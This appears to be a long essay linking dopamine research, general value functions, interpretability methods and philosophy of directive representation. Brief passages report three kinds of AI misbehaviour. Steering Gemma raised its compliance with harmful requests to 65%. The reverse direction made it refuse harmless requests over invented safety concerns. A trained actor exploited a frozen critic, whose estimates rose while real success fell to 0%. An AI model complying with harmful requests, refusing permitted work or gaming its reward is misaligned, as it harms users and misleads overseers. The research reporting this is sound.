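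Much of this work comes from Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory and its collaborators. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), working at a different laboratory, paired two neutral cues and then followed one with a mild shock. Drugs that blocked either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors while the two cues were being paired weakened the rats' later fear of the other cue. But the drugs acted on the whole brain, so they may have impaired attention rather than an error signal.

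### Predicting one's own actions

One of these signals concerns the animal's own behaviour. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to one port when they heard mostly low tones and to another when they heard mostly high ones, and rewarded correct choices. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, which is its back end. Dopamine there rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the one being recorded, and barely responded to rewards.

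They argue that this dopamine carries an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly that action was predicted. Suppose a mouse goes left on half of the trials with low tones. The predicted strength of going left is 0.5, so the error when it goes left is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left on nine trials in ten, that error falls to 0.1. In GVF terms, the cumulant is 1 for arriving at the left port and 0 otherwise, and the sum stops after one step.

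The dopamine signal behaved in this way, shrinking by 1.19 standard deviations between the first and last training sessions in nine mice. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal for the same movement grew by 1.81 standard deviations in six mice. A reward that was larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal.

To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, on trials where the sound favoured the port on the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that port, by 2.07 standard deviations at the higher light power. The measurements came from 13 hemispheres in seven mice, so they aren't fully independent. Releasing the dopamine when the mouse learned the outcome had almost no effect. The mice also neither sought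 nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation apparently wasn't pleasant or unpleasant.

Greenstreet and colleagues confirmed in a computer model that a system that learns only from this error can't learn the task. If the mouse goes left half the time, the system learns to go left half the time. But if learning from reward raises the proportion to 70%, the errors average 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the system starts to strengthen the new habit. A model with both kinds of learning learned faster than a model with reward learning alone. In mice, temporarily silencing neurons in the tail made little difference early in training, but it increasingly affected choices once the mice were right on about 65% of trials.

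If this account is correct, a number can direct action without predicting reward. The system predicts what the mouse will do in response to a sound, and that prediction then makes the mouse do it. Such a prediction tends to come true because it causes the action, as when a robot cuts its motors whenever it predicts that it will stop. Reward still matters because it initially led the mouse to choose the action, but the habit doesn't record how much reward the action brought.

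### Value, salience or movement

Researchers disagree about how much these results should change the standard view of dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) still describes the reward account as one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience.

One could defend that account by widening what counts as value. New sounds might be valuable because they could carry useful information, or rats that had already found food in the test chamber might expect any sound there to lead to more. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to the unpredictable sounds should then have grown with training, as it does for a cue that predicts food, but it shrank. This is a good reply to the second suggestion but a weaker one to the first, because the value of novelty would also fade with training. The exchanged sounds are harder to explain, unless an unexpected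 combination is valuable in itself, in which case "value" means little more than surprise.

Value may play a larger part in the final stage, after the food training. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* reports that dopamine neurons respond to a sound whose value the rat could only have inferred. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* interprets this as the neurons using a prediction of reward. Costa and colleagues expected dopamine release to show the same pattern, but in their control rats it was similar for the sound that led indirectly to food and the control sound. The rats still searched more during the first sound. Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine release can differ from the neurons' firing. Whatever the reason, the dopamine they measured at the sound's onset doesn't explain why the rats searched.

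Salience is a more serious rival explanation. A salient event attracts attention, for example because it is loud, new or surprising. Schultz (2016) describes a dopamine response that first detects an event unselectively and only later reflects its value. A signal that meant only "something unexpected happened" would fit most of the flavour and sound results. It could speed up learning, but couldn't specify that a GVF for chocolate should go down and one for vanilla should go up. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) counter in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the pattern of firing across a group of neurons reflects which flavour was unexpected. Costa and colleagues add that surprise depends on a prediction. This is true, but their measurements combine the dopamine from many neurons and so can't show whether each prediction has its own error.

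Some dopamine activity also accompanies movement. *The timing of action determines reward prediction signals in identified midbrain dopamine neurons* describes the activity during learning as a sum of responses to cues and to the start of movements. Greenstreet and colleagues found that the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum shrank with training, even after they accounted for speed and turning angle, and that releasing dopamine there didn't make mice move. These findings are strong evidence that the signal isn't a simple movement command.

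Greenstreet and colleagues' claim that the signal doesn't respond to reward is a little less secure. They excluded eight mice whose recordings showed reward responses because they thought the fibres had probably missed the tail. They examined the brains of six of these mice to check. The same region also responds to threats, even in the same mice. The researchers suggest that different neurons carry the two signals, but they didn't test this.

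### What carries over to GVFs

The animal studies make it more plausible that a brain learns many predictions with errors like those in Horde, and that some of these predictions have no visible effect until the animal has a use for them. They don't show that the predictions are GVFs, because a rat that has learned that a tone follows a noise needs to predict only one event ahead, whereas a GVF can add up a signal over a long period by bootstrapping. Researchers could test for bootstrapping by training rats on a chain of three neutral sounds and checking whether the error moves back from the third sound to the second and then to the first. The evidence that dopamine errors move back in this way is much stronger for reward than for neutral events.

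An engineer can read a robot's cumulant, its update rule and the program that chooses its actions, and check that no part of the code uses a prediction. With a rat, researchers have to infer all of these from behaviour and from recordings of a small part of the brain, and different behavioural tests can give different answers. If Sharpe and colleagues had tested the rats only with the levers, they might have concluded that the rats had learned nothing about the noise.

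Researchers also can't switch off a rat's learning after the first stage, because the rat still has to learn about the food, whereas Sutton and colleagues could switch off learning before testing their control demons. The cleanest test would copy the predictions one rat had learned by the end of the first stage into another rat that had learned only about the food. Predictions stored as a table of numbers are easy to copy this way, but a rat's predictions can't be copied.

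## Value-like quantities inside trained networks

An engineer can copy or overwrite every number in a trained neural network, but most are unlabelled. Anyone testing whether a network acts on an estimate of future reward has to first find the estimate, then check that changing it changes what the network does. In some systems the designers have labelled the estimate, which makes the second step easy.

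### Three systems that estimate future reward

A deep Q-network outputs one estimate for each available action, and a program takes the action with the highest estimate. If an engineer raised a lower estimate above all the others, the system would immediately take the corresponding action.

In an actor–critic system, altering the critic's estimates after training would leave every action the same, because only the training uses them.

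AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, applies its value network to positions that might arise several moves later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play to a new position, where the network outputs a value for it and a probability for each possible next move. The program then updates the average value of every move along the line and uses these averages to help choose which lines to explore next. After the simulations, it usually plays the move they tried most often.

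A single altered value therefore has a much smaller effect than in a deep Q-network. In AlphaZero, a related program, values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). If 400 simulations have passed through a move, changing one of their values by 1 changes the move's average by only 0.0025. An error in the value of every position that follows the move would matter far more. The original AlphaGo had some protection against such errors because it mixed the value network's output with the result of playing the game out from the same position (*Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2021). With equal weights, an error of 0.4 in the network's output would become an error of 0.2 in the mixture.

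| System | What uses the estimate when the system acts | Effect of altering it at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | A program that picks the highest | Changes the action if a different estimate becomes the highest |
| Actor–critic | Nothing | None |
| AlphaGo | A search through possible continuations | Changes the move if the search shifts enough |

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin draws a similar contrast between a deep Q-network, whose outputs are the end result of evaluating actions, and AlphaGo, whose values are inputs to further processing. He also points out that AlphaGo's values affect its moves even when it is receiving no reward and not learning.

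### Keeping or discarding the critic

Some critics can't guide actions after training because they need information that is available only during training. *EVOL* (2026) describes a system that recommends a sequence of topics to a student. During training, its critic receives data on how a simulated student's knowledge changes from topic to topic. A real tutoring system can't observe these changes in advance, so the deployed system uses only the actor, which receives the student's initial knowledge.

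Other systems keep the critic. The robot in *DexWAC* (2026) has an actor that proposes eight short sequences of actions, and a program carries out the one with the highest Q-value. Altering the Q-values could make the robot choose a different sequence, but only from those the actor proposed. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) takes language models trained by an actor–critic method and uses their critics to guide a search over possible continuations of a text. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) removes the actor and generates each action by moving in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

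So a critic's training doesn't determine whether its estimates will affect actions later. An engineer can decide that at deployment.

A critic that is deleted after training can still have a large effect during training. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that an actor trained to raise the estimates of a critic that had stopped learning came to produce outputs that the critic wrongly rated highly. Between 250 and 1,500 training steps, the critic's estimate of the log-odds of success rose from about 3 (a probability of about 95%) to over 80, while the actual success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Retraining the critic after every change to the actor kept the critic's estimates realistic.

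### Can a system learn to act without values?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains represent action values. Some critics of the idea prefer to model animals with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply that these methods also need values, but for learning rather than acting.

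Their argument rests on the policy-gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change a policy's weights θ to increase the expected return:

average of Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The first factor, Q, is the value of action a. The second is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. Q determines how strongly to push the weights in that direction. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, replaces Q with the return the agent collected after the action.

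The warehouse robot shows why the immediate reward isn't enough. Turning left at the junction leads to a return of 9 and turning right to a return of 7.29, so on average left gets the stronger push. But neither turn brings any immediate reward, so if the algorithm used only that, both pushes would be zero and the robot would never learn which way to turn. Fox and Loewenstein suggest that researchers overlook this because many experiments reward each choice straight away, with no later consequences, which makes expected reward and value the same.

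They call the values in REINFORCE "volatile" because the agent uses each one for an update and then discards it. Q-learning instead keeps its values and has a volatile policy, which it works out from the values whenever it has to act.

The argument that policy-gradient learning depends on value is convincing. It is less clear that the agent represents value, because REINFORCE adds up the return after the rewards have arrived, so the return is a record and not a prediction. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge that some versions of the method don't represent this total directly, although one could calculate it from what they store.

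By their argument, values may have shaped everything a REINFORCE policy does without leaving any estimate of value for someone to find in the trained network.

### Decoding and intervention

Researchers usually look for an unlabelled estimate by training a linear probe. The probe predicts a quantity as w·x + b, where x is the list of activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given input). Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on examples where they already know the quantity. If the probe also works on new examples, they can decode the quantity from the network.

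Finding information about value in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents whose actor and critic shared their early layers with agents whose actor and critic were separate networks. In one set of games, separating them increased the information about state values by 41% in the critic's features and by 37% in the actor's. An actor doesn't output values, but the information it needs to act well may also help predict future reward. Even an accurate value may have no effect on what an agent does. For example, the values that Sutton and colleagues' control demons learned while their robot spun at random didn't affect its movements.

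A probe can also compute the answer itself from information that the network only passes along. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the raw input. If the second probe does equally well, the first shows little about what the network has computed.

Testing for use requires changing the activations and observing what the network does. There are three common ways:

- Ablation removes information, for instance by setting some neurons to zero.
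- Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another run with a different input.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations, often the probe's own weights w.

Almost any large change to a network will disrupt it, so a claim that the network uses a value-like quantity needs controls. Changes of the same size to random or unrelated features should have less effect. Researchers should also predict how the behaviour will change, not just that it will get worse, and check that unrelated abilities remain intact.

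### Where the cheese is

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the corner anyway.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. They replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes, then checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

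Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value also often redirected the network to the corresponding part of the maze, though this did not work for every location. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the channels may work more like a belief about where the goal is. Editing them affects the network's behaviour, seemingly by changing where it locates the cheese rather than whether it heads for cheese.

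### Plans in a box-pushing game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for predictions of an agent's future moves in its network's activations. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. These probes did much better than probes trained on the raw board.

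The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. These are the results for the agent's third layer, over 200 levels of each type:

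| Type of level | Probe vectors | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Still, this is strong evidence that the agent uses the predictions, because the researchers specified a route in advance and the agent usually took it. The activations predict the agent's own moves, and changing the prediction changes the moves, as seemed to happen with the action predictions in mice.

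### Errors in a language model

Language models learn mainly to predict text, but they can also learn from rewards described in their input, without any change to their weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) examines whether Llama 3 70B does this with something like TD errors. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that redescribe a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

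In one task, Llama had to make two choices in a row and received a reward only after the second. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of a Q-learning program fitted to Llama's choices. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama earned less reward and behaved less like the program. Removing the feature least related to TD errors didn't make Llama behave less like the program, but this is a fairly weak control because such a feature might rarely be active.

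In another task, which had no reward, Llama read a list of names produced by a random walk through a network of 15 points in three clusters, and had to predict the next name. The successor representation, which predicts how often each point will come up, can also be learned with TD errors. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with those errors, while the highest correlation any feature had with a simpler signal, surprise at the next name, was 0.18. Setting the TD-like feature to zero lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Because the walk was random, even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time, so the drop is larger than it looks.

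The researchers searched many features in 80 layers for the best match, so they were likely to find some correlation by chance. But they ran the same kind of search for the competing signals and found weaker matches. The graph task is the closest language-model counterpart to the experiment in which rats learned, without food, which sound follows which.

### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons they had found in language models were necessary for reasoning. They set the top 1% of these neurons in one layer to zero and gave the model 500 mathematics problems. Its usual accuracy was 75.2%. Averaged over four layers, the results were as follows:

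| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that predict the next word | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

In a separate experiment on one layer, accuracy fell by 16 to 40 percentage points on three reasoning tests but changed by less than 4 points on two factual recall tests.

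The experiment has good controls and shows that the neurons matter, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as estimates of its chance of success. Removing such an estimate might make a model overconfident or cause it to give up too early, but it is harder to see why that would reduce accuracy to 1.2%, as happened in one layer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which could matter for other reasons. Factual answers are also usually shorter than worked solutions, so damage has less time to build up. A more informative test would raise or lower the estimate and check whether the model becomes less or more likely to start over.

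Xu and colleagues also found neurons that track TD errors. At the end of each paragraph, a program generated four candidates for the next one, scored them with a probe on these neurons and kept the best. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program picked candidates at random. The probe's score directed the model's reasoning because the researchers added a program that used it to choose paragraphs. The improvement doesn't show that the model uses those neurons in a similar way by itself.

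### Preferences that steer one model but not another

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of successful decoding with almost no effect from intervention. The researchers repeatedly offered two language models a choice between two tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story. They calculated a score for each task from these choices and trained a linear probe to predict the score from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

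The probe seems to reflect more than the content of a task. It normally rated harmless responses above harmful ones in Gemma, but telling Gemma to play an evil character reversed the order. A probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text showed a smaller gap but no reversal.

To steer Gemma, the researchers added the probe's vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the direction, the probability that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

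An accurate probe didn't guarantee an effective intervention in Qwen. Steering at the layer where the probe worked best changed the probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma at the same relative strength. Steering up to 40 times as strongly never changed it by more than 0.17, and steering at five other layers was no more effective. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends its input through different parts of the network depending on the content, which may make it harder to steer with a change at a single layer. Qwen may still use its preference information in some form that this method didn't affect.

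In Gemma, a probe could also read the preference in layers where patching had almost no effect on the choice. The researchers gave the model the same two tasks in the opposite order and patched in the activations from that run at the marker that ends the user's message. Patching a single layer reversed most choices between layers 28 and 34, but had almost no effect from layer 35 onward, apparently because Gemma had already used the information by then.

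### What an intervention can miss

Adding the preference direction to Gemma's activations controlled its choices almost completely, but when Gilg and colleagues removed the direction, 98–99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices.

Redundancy could explain this. Suppose a network keeps two copies of an estimate and acts on the larger one. If both copies are 9, setting one to zero changes nothing because the other is still 9, but raising one to 20 changes the value the network acts on. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't prove that a network makes no use of the information, particularly when other parts carry it too, as in the maze solver.

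Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can push activations to levels that never occur naturally and so reveal a way to control the network that the network doesn't normally use. It can also change more than the researchers intended. Applying Gemma's preference vector to a whole prompt raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and doubling the strength made 97% of its responses incoherent. Steering in the other direction made it refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. A vector with all these effects may represent something broader than a preference between tasks.

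The strongest evidence that a network uses an estimate is therefore that a small change, within the normal range of activations, shifts behaviour in the direction researchers predicted, while similar changes elsewhere don't. The Sokoban experiments come close to this. Such evidence can establish that the estimate guides what the network does in the situations tested, but it doesn't show that the estimate is a value, because beliefs can guide behaviour too. In the delivery robot, temperature readings could correct a false prediction of heat but not a changed weight. Researchers could look for the same difference in a trained network by editing an activation, giving the network evidence against the edit, and observing whether its behaviour returns to normal.

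## Does use alone make a value directive?

Whether a value is an instruction depends partly on what counts as an instruction, which philosophers disagree about. General value functions (GVFs) provide unusually clear test cases, because two GVFs can be identical while only one of them affects what a robot does.

### The argument from GVFs

Cases like these suggest the following argument:

1. A value that predicts reward and a GVF that predicts some other signal have the same mathematical form.
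2. Some values of this form direct nothing, such as a prediction that a program only writes to a disk.
3. So the form isn't enough to make a value directive.
4. The values in an ordinary greedy agent are directive.
5. So something besides the form helps to make them directive.
6. The most obvious difference is that a program uses the greedy agent's values to choose actions.
7. So use makes a value directive.

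The first premise is true by definition, because reward is one possible cumulant. Steps 3 and 5 are deductive if there is some reason why one value is directive and another isn't. The last step is an inference to the best explanation, and use isn't the only difference between a greedy agent's values and a logged prediction. The agent's values usually predict reward, for instance, and somebody usually built them to guide behaviour.

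A value can have features that suit it for control, beyond the shared form, and still not direct action. Sutton and colleagues' idle control demons had action values and a greedy target policy, but their robot spun at random. A program that learns a warehouse robot's Q-values from recordings of a human driver has both of these features and reward as well, yet no robot ever has to act on what it learns.

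The second premise is more troublesome, because "direct" can mean either to affect behaviour or to give an instruction. Either can happen without the other, since an unopened order is still an instruction and wind moves a leaf without instructing it. If the premise means only that a logged prediction has no effect on behaviour, it is clearly true, but then the argument shows only that an equation can't move a robot by itself. If it means that the logged prediction isn't an instruction, it needs a theory of instructions to support it.

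Four cases show how the main theories differ. The first is a logged prediction, and the second is a control demon that is learning but idle. In the third, a reflex lowers a shutter over a robot's camera whenever the predicted light is above 5. The fourth is a greedy agent.

### What a value is for

On Millikan's account, a representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it toward producing a certain result. A thing's function, in her sense, is roughly what earlier things of its type did that explains why there continue to be more of them. A thing may perform its function only rarely. The blink reflex can go off needlessly most of the time, but animals have it because it sometimes keeps something out of the eye. Similarly, desires are directive even if most are never satisfied and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can't be.

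A description, unlike a directive, describes a condition that must hold for it to serve its function in the normal way. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet helps a person stay dry in the normal way only if there is an umbrella there.

A learning robot will often have estimates that no robot has had before, so it isn't obvious how they could have a function that depends on history. In Millikan's example, a chameleon's skin may form a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is the function of the mechanism that produced it. A new estimate could get its function from the learning mechanism in the same way.

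On this account, the logged prediction is purely descriptive if its job is to inform engineers. The prediction behind the shutter reflex is like the hen's food call, which both describes and directs. It varies with the light ahead and produces a matching response without any inference, so it can mean both "bright light ahead" and "close the shutter". A greedy agent's values also describe and direct, although the instruction comes from comparing them.

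Sutton and colleagues trained the idle control demon so that it could control the robot later. Millikan allows a speaker's purpose to give words a function beyond their usual one, and it seems reasonable to extend this to a designer's purposes. The demon's values would then be directive even during the random spinning, just as a shopping list is a shopping list before anyone goes shopping. If the researchers had trained the same demon only to study learning, its values would not be directive.

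Millikan also mentions a human parallel. The neuroscientist Jeannerod suggested that imagining a movement and performing it partly use the same brain area. He also suggested that people can imagine moving without doing so because the brain inhibits the usual connections to the motor pathways. An idle control demon would be similar, because its values are of a kind that normally guides movement but the connection to movement is missing.

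### How much the receiver has to decide

A second approach starts from signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both benefit if the act suits the state. Suppose one monkey calls when it sees a leopard and another climbs a tree when it hears the call. The call could equally mean "leopard" or "climb". Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such meanings as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives.

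Lewis suggested telling indicative signals from imperative ones by who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative, like a statement, if the receiver has to work out what to do, and imperative if the sender has already worked it out and the receiver just acts. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, develops this idea and counts as deliberation any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output, such as a decision. He applies it to vervet monkeys, which usually run straight up a tree when they hear the leopard alarm. When they hear the snake alarm, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do. The leopard alarm is therefore more like a command and the snake alarm more like a statement, though Huttegger treats the difference as a matter of degree.

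Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reviews two objections. Zollman points out that each signal in Huttegger's model carries perfect information about both the state and the act, whereas a command should determine the act without determining the state. Franke objects that linguists don't identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. This objection matters less for robots than for languages, since an engineer can read a robot's program and see how much processing comes between a value and an action.

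In Chen's own model, one part of a message reports a fact and the other marks whether that fact is enough to determine the right act. If it is, Chen interprets the message as imperative. If the receiver must also consider something that only the receiver can observe, the message is indicative. The same fact can therefore appear in a command or in a statement. This distinction fits GVFs well. A prediction of 10 units of light is enough to set the shutter, but a greedy program can't choose an action from it without the value of the other action.

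On this approach, the shutter reflex is the most directive of the four cases. A single value in a greedy agent is much less directive, though the values of all the available actions together determine the choice. The logged prediction and the idle demon direct nothing, because no act depends on them. On this account, a signal can also become less directive while its sender stays the same, as when the human player in Frost Hollow began to weigh the co-agent's warnings against his own count.

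In *Directive Content*, Butlin (2021) asks whether a representation instructs its consumer to perform an action or only attributes a certain value to it. He argues that there is much to be said for a stricter view of directive content than the liberal one that may seem the default. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) counts Butlin among the philosophers who think that a representation is more directive the more tightly it is connected to behaviour. On that reading, Butlin's account gives roughly the same verdicts as Huttegger's. A single Q-value would mostly describe how good an action is, and the instruction would appear only once a program had picked the action with the highest Q-value.

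### Several ways to the same outcome

Ward argues that a tight connection to behaviour isn't enough to make something a representation. The heart reliably makes the blood distribute oxygen, and a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but neither represents a command to do so. She calls such things triggers. They are directive states because they shape what a system does, but they are not representations.

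Ward holds that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or pick it in the garden. The intention explains why the person would get the ingredient in many different circumstances. It still meets Ward's requirement if the person always goes to the same shop, as long as it could have worked in other ways.

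The state must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes to it lead to correspondingly small changes in the outcome. Brain states that keep a person balanced help them throw a ball, but these states don't represent throwing, because they contribute to almost every other action too.

On Ward's account, the shutter reflex seems to be a mere trigger, since the robot can use the prediction to protect the camera in only one way. The conclusion would change if the robot could also turn away from the light or back out of the room, and chose whichever would work, even if the prediction and the threshold stayed the same. Only the program that responds to them would have to differ, so Ward's account is also about use, but it requires flexible use.

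One difficulty is that any behaviour can be divided into finer ones. The shutter's motor might draw more current when the hinge is stiff, and somebody could call that a different way of closing the shutter. Ward discusses the same problem for a heart that beats 80 or 90 times a minute, and suggests two possible replies. The first is that scientists' explanatory purposes determine which differences matter, in which case whether something is a representation would also depend on those purposes. The second is that two behaviours count as different only if the system that consumes the representation treats them differently. The second reply works well for the shutter, because its program has only one closing command.

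The greedy agent is harder to classify. The value for turning left at the junction can produce only a left turn, and changing it from 10 to 9 has no effect if the other value is 2. By itself, it looks like a trigger at most. The whole value function is a better candidate for directing action, because it can lead the robot to the bright room by different movements from different starting points, and changing which room has the highest values changes where the robot goes. But Ward's examples are mostly temporary states, such as an intention or a pattern of neural activity, so applying her account to a stored table is questionable. Goal weights fit her conditions better, since raising the delivery robot's penalty for heat makes it run cooler by whatever means are available.

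The idle control demon doesn't shape the robot's behavior. It could if somebody connected it to the wheels, but Ward's examples of what a state could do involve changes in circumstances, such as an injured finger or an obstacle, not changes to the system's wiring. If rewiring counted, almost any stored number could qualify.

### Where the verdicts differ

None of these authors discusses the four cases, so every verdict in this table comes from applying their accounts. Their own verdicts are about examples such as the hen's call, the monkeys' alarms and the heart. The columns give verdicts based on a value's function (Millikan), how directly it leads to an act (Huttegger), and whether it can achieve an outcome in different ways (Ward). Butlin's account belongs in the "Directness" column if Ward's reading of it is right.

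| Case | Function | Directness | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged prediction | Only describes | Directs nothing | Directs nothing |
| Idle control demon | Directive if built to guide action | Directs nothing | Directs nothing while idle |
| Threshold reflex | Describes and directs | Strongly directive | A trigger, not a representation |
| Greedy agent | Describes and directs | Weak for one value, strong for all of a state's values together | Perhaps a representation, if taken as a whole |

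The disagreement about the reflex is the most striking, and published views disagree in a similar way. *Valent Representation* describes a simple creature with a node that detects heat and makes the creature back away, which lowers the heat and reduces the node's activity. On that view, the one node is both descriptive and directive. Ward considers a very similar mechanism, the Watt governor, whose spinning arms rise as a steam engine speeds up and partly close the valve that supplies its steam. She denies that the arms represent how far the valve should open, because they can move it in only one way.

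This may be partly a dispute about the word "representation". Both sides agree that a high prediction closes the shutter, and an engineer who knows the program can predict the robot's behaviour without taking a side. Ward points out that accounts based on directness usually assume that a signal is a representation and ask what kind it is, while she asks whether it is one at all. If so, a signal may be both "strongly directive" and a "trigger".

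The disagreement about the idle demon, by contrast, is about more than words. It concerns whether a value that nothing acts on now can still be an instruction because of its past or its intended future.

### Function and present use

Suppose a cable comes loose inside the greedy robot, so that its values no longer affect the wheels. If values are directive only while they are in use, these values stopped being directive when the cable came loose, and the robot is not failing to follow any instruction. It is more natural to say that the robot is broken because it no longer does what its values direct.

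If a defender of use appeals to how the robot uses its values under normal conditions, the account depends on function or history again. "Normal" has to mean either how the robot is supposed to work, which is its function, or how it usually has worked, which is its history.

Millikan argues that any theory of representation has to explain how misrepresentation is possible. Directives must also be able to fail, and Butlin, in a definition that Ward quotes, says that they can be satisfied or unsatisfied. If a value directed whatever the system happened to do because of it, no directive could ever go unsatisfied. A shutter that jammed open would not count as a failure, because the prediction would have directed it only to stay open. So if "use" means only a value's current effect, use alone can't make the value directive, because there also has to be a standard that the effect can fail to meet.

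Signalling games support the same conclusion. For Huttegger, signals have no meaning until senders and receivers have settled into a stable way of using them, so a single response to a signal wouldn't be enough to give it meaning.

A table's history can also mislead us about how it will direct action. Suppose an engineer takes a table of light values that has led greedy robots to light for years and installs it in the robot with the film, which always picks the lowest value. This robot reliably goes to the dark, the opposite of what the table's history would lead us to expect. One could reply that the engineer's intention gives the table a new function, which is a reasonable answer for machines that people design.

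When nobody intended a value to do anything in particular, as with predictions that arise during training, its function has to come from what training selected for. The value is directive only if training selected it for guiding action, because training can preserve a prediction for other reasons. The answers to the discovered GVF questions, for instance, have the function of improving an agent's features, which isn't directive.

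Because function consists mostly of past and intended use, it doesn't replace use in the argument from GVFs. For predicting what a robot will do next, its present program matters and its history is at best a clue. But present use isn't enough to establish what the robot's values direct it to do, including when something goes wrong.

### Values that suit control

Another objection is that some formal features, such as being defined for an action or having a greedy target policy, make a value directive. It seems odd to learn such a value without planning to act on it.

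Millikan considers the idea that animals perceive opportunities for action, such as a gap to pass through or an object to grasp. She argues that such a perception is directive because representing what can be done would be pointless if it never led to action. An action value also represents something an agent can do, so her argument is a reason to take seriously the idea that use alone makes a value directive.

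But it can be useful to represent an action in order to avoid it. For example, a robot can learn a value for driving on that predicts how soon it would hit a wall, and use that value to decide when to brake instead.

A value with a greedy target policy can also be purely descriptive. Suppose a warehouse owner trains a control demon whose cumulant is the number of parcels stolen. It estimates that a thief who always made the best choice would take 12 parcels by starting at the back door and 3 by starting at the front, so the owner puts a new lock on the back door. These values are assigned to actions, are computed with a maximum over actions and may be perfectly accurate, but they describe what a thief could achieve and don't direct the owner to steal anything.

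The formal features are still evidence. Researchers who found a value with a greedy target policy in an unfamiliar network would have good reason to look for a part of the network that maximises it, but they would still have to find that part.

### Is reward special?

Reward may seem different from light or motor heat because the system was built to increase it. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue that value estimates in reinforcement learning are goal-directed representations whose success depends on maximising reward rather than on being true. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, and neither animal is mistaken about sugar.

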